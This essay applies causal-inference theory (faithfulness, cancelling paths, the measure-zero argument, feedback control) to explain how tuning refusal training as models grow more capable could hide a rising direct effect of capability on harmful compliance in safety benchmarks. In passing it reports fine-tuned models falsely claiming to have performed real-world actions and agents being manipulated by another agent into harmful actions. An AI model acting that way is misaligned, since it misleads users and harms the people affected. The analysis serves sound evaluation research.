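# Why training against a safety benchmark can cancel the measured effect of capability on harmful compliance

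## Causal graphs, refusal training and safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark for language models is a fixed set of harmful requests and a method for scoring the answers. Suppose a developer builds five models, each more capable than the one before, and every one complies with 2% of the requests in the same benchmark. Capability and harmful compliance are then uncorrelated across the five models. Capability may have no effect on compliance, or it may have an effect that the developer cancelled by giving each stronger model just enough extra refusal training to bring the figure back to 2%. The scores would be the same in both cases. Statistical methods for finding causes usually favour the first explanation because they assume faithfulness, which means roughly that variables with no statistical connection have no causal connection either.

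Real results can come fairly close to this pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the share of harmful requests that five recent Claude models handled harmlessly. Subtracting those shares from 100 leaves 2.91% for Mythos 5, 3.06% for Fable 5, 3.33% for Sonnet 5, 3.66% for Opus 5 and 5.33% for Fable 5.1. These figures span only about 2.4 percentage points, in a period when capabilities rose quickly, although Fable 5.1 did worse than the others by more than the margins of error. Anthropic had earlier described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as similar to its previous models on such requests, and then Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8.

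### Refusal training and the harmful compliance rate

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. The part of this later stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests is called refusal training. Developers can increase it by adding examples, running more training steps or penalising harmful answers more heavily. Treating the amount of refusal training as a single quantity, T, is a simplification.

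T covers only what training does to the model itself. OpenAI lists trained refusals as one layer of the safeguards on its Astra model, alongside separate classifiers and offline misuse detection. A classifier that blocks a conversation can prevent harm without changing the model's tendency to comply.

Measuring harmful compliance requires a fixed set of prompts and a judge, usually another language model. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) this way. Their judges labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The harmful compliance rate, R, is the percentage of harmful prompts that receive an unsafe response. On the OR-Bench benchmark, R was 0.00% for Falcon-3-7B and 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

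R can't be inferred from a model's overall refusal rate. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the benign prompts in that benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the harmful ones. Even on harmful prompts, a model may respond harmlessly without refusing, for example by answering a safer version of the question.

Measured compliance also depends on the judge. Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families, which gave similar figures for unnecessary refusals but substantially different ones for harmful compliance. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge, and three human annotators agreed with it in 80% of cases. With error on that scale, a difference between 2% and 3% may come from the judge. Comparing models therefore requires the same judge and the same prompts, and developers change both. Anthropic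 notes that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because of routine updates to the evaluation.

R also counts how often a model complies, regardless of how much harm the answer could do. The GPT-5 judge marked a response as compliant if it fulfilled the request in any capacity. The prompts included a request for a dirty joke, so telling the joke would count as much as giving working instructions for a weapon. Anthropic's grading is deliberately conservative, and some of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use while giving procedural detail. In one, the model refused to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer.

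A model can agree to a harmful request and still give very little help. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) examined models that the researchers had trained further, rewarding compliance, to remove their refusals. These models agreed to harmful requests whether or not they could carry them out, and in one example the model claimed to have completed a real-world action that it had no means of performing. A judge that scores willingness would give such a model a very high R, even though some of its answers would be useless. In the opposite and more worrying case, two models could both comply with 2% of prompts while the stronger one gives far more dangerous answers when it complies.

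### What an arrow means

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows join variables. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. The way to test this is to fix the other variables in the graph at some values, change X from outside, and see whether Y changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains this with a gas grill. The knob controls the gas, the gas feeds the flame and the flame cooks the meat. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it changes the flame, and so how well the meat cooks, but doesn't move the knob. The arrows show this direction of influence, which the correlation between knob and flame does not.

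Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If the graph contains only the striking of a match and its lighting, the strike is a direct cause. If the graph also includes the heat of the match tip, the strike acts through the heat, as Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines point out in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*.

For the five models, three variables are enough: capability (C), refusal training (T) and the harmful compliance rate (R).

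```
C ───(+)───> T ───(−)───> R
C ──────────(+)─────────> R
```

The arrow from C to T means that a developer who builds a more capable model gives it more refusal training. Whether developers do this, and by what rule, depends on their decisions rather than on how neural networks work. The arrow from T to R is the least controversial of the three, since lowering R is the purpose of refusal training. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than training one model twice with different values of T.

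The graph omits possible common causes of C and T, such as the developer's budget. A rich developer might buy both more capability and more refusal training, so C and T would rise together even if neither affected the other. Adding budget as a fourth variable would deal with this. The simple graph assumes that there is no such common cause, or that all the models come from one developer in similar circumstances.

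### Direct and net effects

Capability affects R through two paths in this graph, and the two effects have opposite signs. Philosophers have argued about such structures since the 1970s, mostly using Germund Hesslow's example of birth control pills. The pills raise the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood, and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger distinguishes the pill's effect along each path from its overall effect.

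The direct effect of capability is what C does to R with refusal training held fixed. The net effect is what C does to R once training has responded. If both relationships are linear, two equations describe the system:

T = αC + U₁

R = γC + βT + U₂

α is how much extra refusal training each unit of capability brings, β is the change in R from each unit of training (negative), and γ is the direct effect of capability on R. U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects T and R, respectively. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a net effect of capability on R of γ + αβ.

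Some invented numbers show how this could produce the five identical scores. Let each unit of capability directly add 3 percentage points to R, let each unit of refusal training remove 1.5 points, and let the developer apply two units of training for every unit of capability. The net effect is 3 + 2 × (−1.5) = 0. With U₂ at a constant 2 points, the models come out like this:

| Capability (C) | Refusal training given (T) | Observed R | R if T had stayed at 2 |
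| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 6 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 8 | 2% | 11% |
| 5 | 10 | 2% | 14% |

The benchmark yields only the third column. The direct effect is in the fourth, which describes models that nobody built.

Real effects are unlikely to be this linear. R must stay between 0% and 100%, and capability may matter little in a model that already refuses nearly everything. The size of the direct effect then depends on where T is fixed. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines a "controlled" direct effect, in which the experimenter sets the other variables to chosen values, so there is one such effect for every value of T. Anthropic already makes "helpful-only" versions of its models with no safeguards, which correspond roughly to T = 0.

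Weinberger prefers the "natural" direct effect because the controlled version doesn't specify which value of T to choose. In the natural version, T keeps the value it would have had if C had not changed. A developer would measure this effect by giving the new model exactly the refusal training its predecessor got, then measuring R. The fourth column of the table does this with the first model as the baseline. In a linear system, the two versions agree.

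### The causal Markov condition

Predicting data from a causal graph requires a further principle, the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, a variable is statistically independent of everything else in the graph except its own effects, given the values of its direct causes. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines illustrate it with a child who catches chicken pox at daycare and develops a rash. Once she has the infection, where she caught it makes no difference to the rash. The condition can fail if the graph omits a common cause of two of its variables, which is one reason the developer's budget matters.

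If capability affected neither refusal training nor harmful compliance, the only arrow would run from T to R. The Markov condition would then require C and R to be independent, and we would expect five equal scores. In the full C–T–R graph, an arrow joins every pair of variables, so the condition neither requires nor rules out independence. If α, β and γ happen to balance, C and R will be uncorrelated and the Markov condition will still hold.

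The flat result is therefore compatible with both graphs, and the Markov condition doesn't rule out either one. *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* (Weinberger, 2017) treats this three-variable triangle as the difficult case for causal inference. A careful researcher can detect some other violations of faithfulness because no graph fits the data faithfully, but when the two paths in a triangle cancel, a simpler graph does fit them faithfully.

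### Why capability might raise harmful compliance

This matters only if γ is positive, which nobody has established. There are two main reasons to expect that it is. First, more capable models follow instructions better, and a harmful request is an instruction. Second, they produce more usable answers. A weak model that tries to explain how to break into a server may produce nonsense, which a strict judge would score as harmless, while a strong model's attempt would count towards R. The second reason doesn't apply if the judge counts any attempt as compliance, because better answers then leave R unchanged.

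Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, provide some evidence for a positive effect. They built five simulated settings, such as a travel agency and a small software company, where several AI agents work together, and made one agent try to manipulate the others into harmful actions. The attacks succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time depending on the model, and more capable models were more likely to comply. But each model had received whatever refusal training its developer chose, so the comparison doesn't isolate γ. Manipulation by another agent is also a different test from a list of harmful prompts.

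Capability could also reduce harmful compliance, because a more capable model may be better at recognising a harmful request in disguise. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Either better judgement about requests or better training could explain that result. Hasan and Biswas found that harmful compliance stayed fairly stable within model families across generations and sizes, and they suggest that training objectives matter more than scale. That stability could mean γ is close to zero, but it could also occur if developers kept adjusting refusal training to offset the effect of capability.

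We therefore assume in what follows that γ is positive. If capability instead has no direct effect on R, refusal training has no such effect to offset, and it is not surprising for five models to all score 2%.

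## Faithfulness and the claim that exact cancellation has probability zero

The causal Markov condition can imply that variables are independent but never that they are correlated, so drawing a causal conclusion from five equal scores requires a second principle, usually faithfulness.

Zhang and Spirtes define faithfulness in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*. The distribution of a set of variables is faithful to their true causal graph if the Markov condition, applied to that graph, entails every unconditional and conditional independence in the distribution.

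This is the converse of the Markov condition: every independence in the data must be one that the graph entails.

Suppose capability (C) and harmful compliance (R) are independent. If an arrow ran from C to R, or a chain of arrows led from C through refusal training (T) to R, the graph would not entail that independence. Faithfulness therefore rules out both, so capability has no effect of any kind on compliance. Steel (2006), in *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition*, observes that nearly every study relies on this inference when it finds no significant correlation between two variables and concludes that neither causes the other.

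Strictly, faithfulness is about independence, and two variables can have zero correlation but still depend on each other non-linearly. Most of the debate concerns linear models with normally distributed errors, in which zero correlation and independence are equivalent.

### Hesslow's example with numbers

Hesslow's birth control pills show how the step can fail. Suppose that pregnancy adds 10 cases of thrombosis per 10,000 women and that the pill directly adds 2. Suppose also that 25% of women who don't take the pill become pregnant, against 5% of those who do. With a baseline of 2 cases, these invented figures give the following rates per 10,000:

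| | Not pregnant | Pregnant | Share pregnant | All women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pill | 2 | 12 | 25% | 4.5 |
| Pill | 4 | 14 | 5% | 4.5 |

The last column shows no association between the pill and thrombosis. The pill has no net effect, since putting every woman in this population on it would leave the number of cases unchanged. But it does have a direct effect, because it doubles the risk for a woman who wouldn't become pregnant anyway. A researcher who assumes faithfulness will miss this direct effect and conclude that the pill doesn't affect thrombosis at all.

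In the graph for language models, capability replaces the pill and refusal training replaces pregnancy. A developer who stopped increasing refusal training would be like the woman who wouldn't become pregnant anyway.

### The measure-zero argument

The table depends on an exact match. If 26% of the women without the pill became pregnant, their rate would be 4.6 and the association would reappear. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines turned this kind of observation into a general defence of faithfulness. Steel sets it out for the three-variable triangle, with the equations

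Y = aX + e

Z = bX + cY + e′

Here X, Y and Z correspond to C, T and R, and a, b and c to the earlier α, γ and β. The argument has four steps.

1. The causal graph is fixed, the equations are linear, and the error terms are independent and normal with positive variance. Only six numbers can then differ from one version of the model to another: three coefficients and three variances. Each version is a point in a six-dimensional space.
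2. The net effect of X on Z is b + ac, just as the net effect of C on R was γ + αβ. So X and Z are independent exactly when b + ac = 0.
3. The points that satisfy this equation form a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The surface has zero volume (in technical terms, Lebesgue measure zero), just as a line has no area. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines prove the same for every violation of faithfulness in every linear model of this type.
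4. A set of points with zero volume has zero probability.

It follows that exact cancellation has probability zero. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) still uses this triangle as its example of a violation of faithfulness. When b equals −ac, the X terms in Z cancel and only noise remains.

The first step excludes the five invented models from earlier, in which T was exactly twice C and R never varied. They illustrate the arithmetic of cancellation, but the theorem applies only to noisier systems.

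Steps 2 and 3 are mathematics, while step 4 is a separate assumption. Weinberger illustrates the difference with an infinitely thin dart thrown at a dartboard with a line drawn on it. The line has zero area, but the chance of hitting it also depends on how the throws are distributed.

Steel calls the fourth step L and points out that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines give no reason for it. It is false as a general claim. If we plot every pair of values that two quantities could take as a point in a square, the pairs of equal values lie on the diagonal, which has no area. If zero area always meant zero probability, we could be certain in advance that no two quantities are ever equal.

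So we need to say when L holds. Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward had both suggested that L is reasonable when the causal structure stays the same while the parameters vary independently. Steel shows that these conditions are not enough. For example, one parameter could be either 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, while a second is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 regardless of the first. The two are independent, but all the probability lies on two lines.

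Steel's own sufficient condition is that the parameters are jointly continuous, meaning that no point, line or surface in the parameter space has positive probability. Each parameter must still vary continuously when the others are fixed. Steel thinks this is usually true in biology and social science, where the strength of an effect depends on many shifting factors that nobody coordinates perfectly.

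The condition fails if one parameter is a function of the others. Suppose a developer always sets a, the extra refusal training per unit of capability, to −b/c. Then b and c determine a, and all the probability lies on a surface with no volume. If half of all developers did this, at least half the probability would lie on that surface. Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover object to faithfulness on roughly these grounds, and Steel replies that trying to make two paths cancel doesn't guarantee success.

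It is also unclear at first what it means for a parameter to have a probability, since each coefficient is constant within one population. Weinberger treats the coefficient as depending on a further variable in a larger model. For a, that variable is whatever determines how much refusal training developers add as capability grows. Whether L holds for language models therefore depends on how developers behave, and we can't determine it from geometry.

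The restriction to linear models matters less. Linear models fit a percentage such as R badly, but Christopher Meek proved the corresponding theorem for discrete variables in 1995, and Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, extended it to a wider family of distributions. There is no standard measure of volume when the distributions are unrestricted, so for that case they instead proved that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and that any distribution close enough to a faithful one is also faithful. These results make step 3 more general but do not change step 4.

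### Near cancellation

Even if exact cancellation never happened, near-cancellation would cause the same problem, because a small effect is hard to distinguish from zero with limited data. If the developer of the five invented models adds 1.9 units of refusal training per unit of capability instead of 2, the net effect is 3 − 2.85 = 0.15 percentage points per unit. R then rises by 0.6 points from the weakest model to the strongest, while the direct effect over the same range is 12 points. On a benchmark of 500 prompts, the margin of error for a difference between two such models is about 1.9 points. Reducing that margin to below 0.6 would take almost 5,000 prompts.

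Near cancellations fill a slab around the surface b + ac = 0, so their set has positive volume, unlike the set of exact cancellations. The slab's thickness depends on the smallest correlation detectable in the data. Statisticians therefore often make a stronger assumption, λ-strong faithfulness. It requires every correlation, including those between two variables with others held fixed, to exceed some threshold λ in absolute value unless the graph forces it to be zero.

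Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often this stronger assumption fails. They drew each coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1 and gave every error term a variance of 1. In the three-variable triangle, violations correspond to six surfaces, three flat and three curved. The number of surfaces grows quickly with the number of variables. For graphs with ten variables, each linked on average to two others, the proportion of models that violated the assumption was nearly 1 for λ = 0.1, about 0.9 for λ = 0.01 and about 0.7 for λ = 0.001.

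These proportions overstate the problem in the present case. A model counted as a violation if even one of its correlations was too small, and ten variables have up to 11,520 correlations of this kind. Many of the small ones also come from a single weak arrow rather than from cancellation. For one specified pair, the X and Z of the triangle, the probability that the correlation is too small is roughly 1.15λ under the same assumptions, which is a little over 11% for λ = 0.1 and about 1% for λ = 0.01.

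However, λ must suit the amount of data, and each model supplies only one data point for a correlation between C and R. Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models. With that many, a correlation must exceed about 0.43 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and just over half of all triangles drawn this way have a true correlation below that. With five models, the threshold is 0.88, while the largest true correlation these triangles can have is 0.82. Failing to find a correlation across five models is therefore very weak evidence that there isn't one, even if we ignore the possibility that a developer tuned the result.

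Uhler and colleagues also checked whether near violations come only from weak effects, which would make them fairly harmless. They repeated the simulations excluding coefficients smaller than 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Violations became much rarer in trees, where only one path joins any two variables. In graphs with many parallel paths, the restriction made hardly any difference, because strong effects can offset each other as easily as weak ones.

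All these figures assume that the coefficients are drawn uniformly. *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing* (2012) treats the volume of near violations as a prior probability, which changes with the prior. Uhler and colleagues note that a prior with more weight near zero would produce more violations, and one with more weight on large coefficients would produce fewer. A prior for developers who aim at a fixed refusal rate would be concentrated around the surface where effects cancel exactly, and neither paper calculates that case.

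Near violations also limit what researchers can guarantee about their methods. Zhang and Spirtes explain that, under ordinary faithfulness, a standard method for learning graphs will get the right answer for any given distribution if it has enough data. But no sample size is large enough for every distribution, because a faithful distribution can be arbitrarily close to an unfaithful one. A researcher with a fixed amount of data therefore can't put a limit on the chance of error.

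### Why the data can't reveal cancellation in a triangle

Researchers can detect some failures of faithfulness from the data. Zhang and Spirtes describe two fair coins and a bell that rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they don't. Each coin on its own is independent of the bell, although both affect it. No graph of the three variables is faithful to this pattern.

Cancellation in a triangle leaves no such trace. In the pill example, the data have these features:

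- The pill and pregnancy are dependent.
- Pregnancy and thrombosis are dependent.
- The pill and thrombosis are independent overall, but dependent among women with the same pregnancy status.

A different graph, pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis, entails exactly this pattern. Here the pill and thrombosis are unrelated causes of pregnancy, and unrelated causes become dependent once their common effect is fixed. If a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car, then among cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. So the false graph, unlike the true one, is faithful to the data. It also has one fewer arrow, so a preference for simple explanations would favour it too.

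Zhang and Spirtes prove that any undetectable failure of faithfulness must involve three variables that are all joined to one another. Their proof assumes the Markov condition and the weak further condition that removing arrows from the true graph would break the Markov condition.

Adding a variable can therefore expose the cancellation. In one of their variants, pregnancy causes thrombosis by slowing blood flow, which the researcher measures. The pill and blood flow are then independent among women with the same pregnancy status, which could not happen if both were causes of pregnancy. With blood flow included, no graph fits all the independences any longer. The same method could work for language models if someone measured a quantity through which refusal training affects compliance, provided that capability affected that quantity only through training.

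Knowing the order of events helps even more. We know that thrombosis doesn't cause pregnancy, and a compliance rate measured after training can't affect how much training the model received. Uhler and colleagues point out that once the order of the three variables is known, the problem reduces to checking whether each coefficient is zero. For the direct effect, this means checking whether C predicts R among models with the same T. This requires a measure of T and models that differ in capability after equal refusal training. If T is an exact function of C, as in the invented example, no such models exist.

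### Weaker assumptions and substitutes

Researchers have responded to these problems with weaker assumptions, though much of this work concerns failures like the one with the coins. In *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) allow a variable to be independent of each of its causes separately, as long as it depends on two of them jointly. This covers the coins and some cancellations, but they acknowledge that cancellation in a triangle remains undetectable. Even for the coins, the weaker assumption does not determine the direction of the arrows. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) searches for every graph that fits such an assumption and finds that any of the three variables could be the common effect.

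Instead of relying on exact independence, *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the strength of an observed association limits the strength of the causal dependence behind it. An earlier version of this idea requires the correlation between two variables to be at least k times the direct effect, for some constant k. A weak correlation could then hide only a fairly weak effect.

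Soares and colleagues estimate the limit from past randomised trials on similar problems rather than fixing it in advance. They apply it to hidden common causes of a treatment and an outcome, so their method doesn't directly cover the C–T–R triangle. The requirement that past trials be similar would also matter in safety evaluations, because if developers tune their models to a target, a limit learned from untuned systems would be far too optimistic.

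Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, examines how much longer a confidence interval must be to account for near violations of faithfulness. Zhao compares two intervals for the net effect of a treatment, one for an analyst who knows the graph and one that must be valid for every graph still in contention. For some weak arrows, the second interval is longer by at most a bounded factor. For others, the ratio of the second to the first grows with the square root of the sample size. Since the first interval shrinks at that same rate, the second does not shrink as the analyst collects more data. This happens when two graphs fit equally well but imply effects that differ by a fixed amount. Reporting a separate interval for each candidate graph avoids most of the extra length. However, Zhao still assumes a lower limit of the k type for triangles,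 and any positive k rules out exact cancellation by assumption.

Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) allow exact cancellation in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, but their method requires experiments. They assume only that changing a variable affects those of its direct effects that it can reach by no other path. Applied to language models, their procedure would change capability (C) while the developer responds as usual, which would change T but not R. Changing T by itself would change R. These results would establish the arrows from C to T and from T to R, but not whether there is also an arrow from C to R. The last experiment would change C while holding T fixed, and a change in R would show that the direct arrow exists.

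In linear models, their assumption fails only when a single arrow is too weak to detect, never because two strong paths offset each other. They tested the method on simulated graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows. With large interventions on any number of variables at once, it made about four errors per graph. In a separate test with cancelling paths, methods that relied on independence tests made 15 to 19 errors, while the new method recovered most of the structure. The new method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and it requires interventions. A developer can intervene by training a stronger model with its predecessor's refusal training, but an outside researcher who sees only published scores cannot.

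## Cancellation where a policy, a control system or evolution produces it

Cartwright and Hoover object to the measure-zero argument because, in many of the systems researchers study, somebody coordinates the strengths of the two paths. Cartwright, whom Steel quotes, argues that people who design machines, medical treatments and social policies try to get rid of unwanted side effects, either by following a plan or by fiddling until the side effect goes away. One way is to strengthen a good effect until it offsets the bad one. Hoover made the same point about economic policy. A policymaker aims at exactly the parameter values that the theorem treats as negligible, and "to the degree that policy is successful, such situations are common, not infinitely rare."

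Both allow that faithfulness can be a reasonable assumption. Their claim covers only settings where some process favours balanced paths. Clark Glymour, who proved the theorem with two others, replied to Cartwright that reliable causal inference is impossible without faithfulness. Steel also defends faithfulness, but he rejects this reply. Even if Glymour were right, it would only follow that we can infer less than we had hoped.

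### Roads, speeding and police

Steel's example is a city that widens and resurfaces its roads. Better roads prevent some accidents, but people also drive faster on them, which causes deaths. At first the second effect is larger, so deaths rise. The city then hires more police and raises the fines for speeding. Its budget is tight, so it does just enough to bring the net effect to zero.

Suppose each unit of road improvement directly prevents 6 deaths a year and raises average speed by 5 km/h, and each extra km/h causes 2 deaths a year. The net effect is −6 + 5 × 2 = 4 extra deaths. If the police hold the rise in speed to 3 km/h per unit, the net effect is −6 + 3 × 2 = 0. Across many cities where the police did this, road improvement would be uncorrelated with deaths, as the pill was with thrombosis.

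Steel agrees that this could happen, but he thinks it takes more than good intentions. He imagines a collection of populations, here cities, that share a causal structure but differ in the strengths of the effects. Near cancellation becomes probable if two conditions hold together:

- **Selection:** some process pushes the strengths towards values that cancel.
- **Homogeneity:** nothing else disturbs the strengths, so they stay where the process put them.

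Neither homogeneity nor selection is enough alone. Homogeneity makes the strengths the same in every city, but without selection they need not have values that cancel. If there is selection but no homogeneity, other influences undo the planners' work. For example, petrol gets cheaper or the police chief moves officers to other duties, and speeds gradually rise again. Such disturbances scatter the cities around the point of cancellation, and can also move the average away from it if they tend to push in one direction.

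Weinberger points out that how much this matters depends on the size of the disturbances and on how small a net effect the researcher can detect. In the road example, suppose that a net effect below half a death is undetectable and that the disturbances to the rise in speed are normally distributed around zero. If their standard deviation is 0.1 km/h, about 99% of cities still have an undetectable net effect. The share falls to 38% at 0.5 km/h and 10% at 2 km/h. Steel doesn't estimate the size of the disturbances for any real policy.

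Steel does have a general reason to expect them to be large. Researchers need statistics from large samples to understand societies, organisms and ecosystems, but not simple devices that they can take apart, and he expects parameters to keep shifting in those complex systems. So homogeneity is least likely in the systems where people rely on faithfulness. For the same reason, he thinks examples of simple engineered devices don't count for much against faithfulness.

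Steel's exception is the gene knockout experiment, in which biologists disable a gene and look for what changes. One gene may make a protein that does some job in the cell, while a second gene makes more of a similar protein whenever the first protein runs short. Natural selection would favour a close match between the loss and the replacement, because the organism benefits from keeping the job done at its normal rate. The organisms also come from nearly identical strains that laboratories have raised for generations under standard conditions, so little else varies. Steel cites published cases of almost exact cancellation. He accepts that faithfulness is at best a tentative assumption in these experiments, and says biologists already treat it that way.

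This reply works well if planners calculate the right number of police only once, but less well if they look at the death rate every year and adjust, because they will then correct for the disturbances too.

### Balanced mechanisms in evolved organisms

Living things have many mechanisms that keep internal quantities steady. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that researchers who study them should expect violations of faithfulness from the start. She compares the measure-zero argument to the case of rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers, so that a number drawn at random from the number line would almost certainly be irrational. People still use rational numbers all the time, because they don't come across numbers by random draw. Scientists likewise don't draw organisms at random from the space of possible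 parameters.

Andersen says the theorem assumes that all parameter values are equally probable, but Steel's weaker condition of joint continuity is enough. A distribution with a sharp peak at the balanced values can satisfy that condition and still make near cancellation almost certain, which is all Andersen's argument requires.

Her main example is the sea slug. Species that live on reefs, where salinity varies little, cope with small changes by letting their cells exchange salt and water with the sea. In very fresh or very salty water this exchange would go too far. Species that live in estuaries, where salinity can change greatly with the tide, can also stop the exchange by sealing the mantle, the outer wall of the body. Their muscle cells also have two ion pumps that work together, one for sodium and potassium and one for sodium and chloride. According to Andersen, the salinity inside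 the animal is therefore independent of the salinity outside over the range it normally meets, even though the salinity outside affects the salinity inside in several ways.

Evolution explains the balance. Slugs with badly matched pumps died early and left few offspring, so closely matched pumps became far more common than they would have been by chance. The balance also holds over a range of salinities, so it persists in the kind of variable environment that should have upset it, according to Steel's account.

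The biology doesn't fit the argument neatly. Andersen quotes the biologists Berger and Kharazova, who found that sodium and potassium concentrations in the cells fell in fresher water and rose in saltier water. So the cells did change with the salinity of the sea, even if the balance between the ions stayed the same. And sealing the mantle interrupts an effect rather than offsetting it with an opposite one.

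Andersen answers doubts about exactness by arguing that a near cancellation misleads researchers just as much as an exact one. The timing of measurements can also hide an effect. The system may oscillate around its target in step with the measurements, so that every reading falls at the same point in the cycle. The readings may also be too far apart. If a process returns to equilibrium 50 milliseconds after a disturbance and the instrument takes a reading every 500 milliseconds, a disturbance at a random moment has only a one in ten chance of being detected.

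A well-chosen experiment could expose any of these cancellations, but the experimenter would have to know which variable to disturb, over what range, and how fast to measure the result. That takes much of the causal knowledge the study was meant to supply. Biologists know that salinity matters to slugs, so if they find no correlation, they have reason to look for a mechanism that hides it. Someone who had only the correlations would conclude that salinity has no effect.

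### Matched paths and feedback

Steel illustrates how unlikely exact cancellation is with two children and a bath. One child gets out just as the other gets in, and the water level never moves. Even identical twins who were trying could hardly manage this, since the slightest uncoordinated movement would change the level. But suppose the bath had a float that opened a tap when the water fell and a drain when it rose. This feedback would return the water to the same mark for children of any size, however clumsily they moved, because the float responds to the level itself.

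The city's planners could calculate the number of police in advance or adjust it as they observe deaths. To calculate it, they have to know how many deaths the new roads prevent and how many each extra km/h causes. Suppose they think each extra km/h causes 2 deaths, but it actually causes 3. If they hold the rise in speed to 3 km/h, there will be −6 + 3 × 3 = 3 extra deaths. Planners who know neither figure can keep hiring police until deaths return to their old level. They will stop when the rise in speed is 2 km/h, because the net effect is then −6 + 2 × 3 = 0.

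Weinberger considered this trial-and-error version in 2017 and set it aside. The city improves the roads, and speeds and deaths rise. It then hires police, speeds and deaths fall, and the cycle repeats until deaths return to their original level. Road improvement correlates with deaths in the first round, so the two paths between them never cancel. Deaths stop reflecting the original improvement only later. This is still a failure of faithfulness, but the debate was about whether the parameters of two paths will balance. Weinberger concluded that Cartwright and Hoover could not base their objection on a case where the parameters don't balance.

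Weinberger later gave such cases much more weight. In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (2023), he calls them the most widespread failures of faithfulness and says that policymakers often act more like a thermostat than like someone solving an equation. One of his examples is a man who exercises and loses no weight. The man may plan his meals to replace exactly the calories he burned, or he may just eat when he is hungry, and exercise makes him hungrier.

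### Friedman's thermostat

Economists noticed this statistical problem long before faithfulness had a name. Nelson (2007), in a history of Milton Friedman's views on monetary policy, traces it to a remark that Alan Walters made in 1966. If a central bank perfectly stabilised income growth by adjusting the money supply to offset everything else that affects income, money growth would vary but income growth would not. The two would then be almost uncorrelated, even though money strongly affects income.

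In 1984 Friedman accepted that successful stabilisation would combine a variable money supply with a steady economy, but he replied that in the data, periods of variable money growth were also periods of variable output. He thought this was because central banks had tried to stabilise the economy and made it worse. By 2000 he had changed his mind about the US Federal Reserve's recent record.

Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, compared inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the same room with a fairly good one. The price level depends on the quantity of money, output and velocity (the rate at which money changes hands). Velocity rose to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and fell back by 2003. The Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and increased it to 7.5% during the fall. Inflation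 stayed low and fairly stable throughout.

*The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* quotes the economist Nick Rowe's thermostat example about correlation. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more oil when it is colder outside, so oil use and outdoor temperature have a strong negative correlation. Neither correlates with the indoor temperature. An econometrician who knew nothing about furnaces would conclude that burning oil doesn't warm the house.

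It is hard to tell from the figures alone how much of a weak correlation a thermostat explains. Nelson notes that the link between money and income could look weak because the central bank is making good use of a stable relationship, or because the relationship is changing. Friedman used the thermostat idea only to explain some of the looseness in quarterly data. He also thought that money takes about two years to affect prices. Given that delay, a central bank can't wait to respond until inflation appears, the way a household thermostat waits for the room to cool. It has to forecast, so it needs some of the knowledge that feedback was supposed to make unnecessary.

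### Correlations in a simulated control system

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated control systems, which are devices that draw on a source of energy to hold some quantity at a set value. The simplest has two equations:

du/dt = g(r − y)

y = u + d

Here y is the controlled quantity, such as room temperature, and r is its target value. The controller's output is u, and d is every other influence on y. The first equation makes the output rise while y is too low and fall while y is too high, at a rate set by the gain g. The controller senses y but not d.

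Kennaway set r to 0 and g to 100, so the controller needed about a hundredth of a second to correct an error, and let d drift randomly on a scale of about one second. A run of 1,000 seconds gave these correlations:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output and controlled quantity | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.043 |
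| Disturbance and output | No, only through the controlled quantity | −0.999 |

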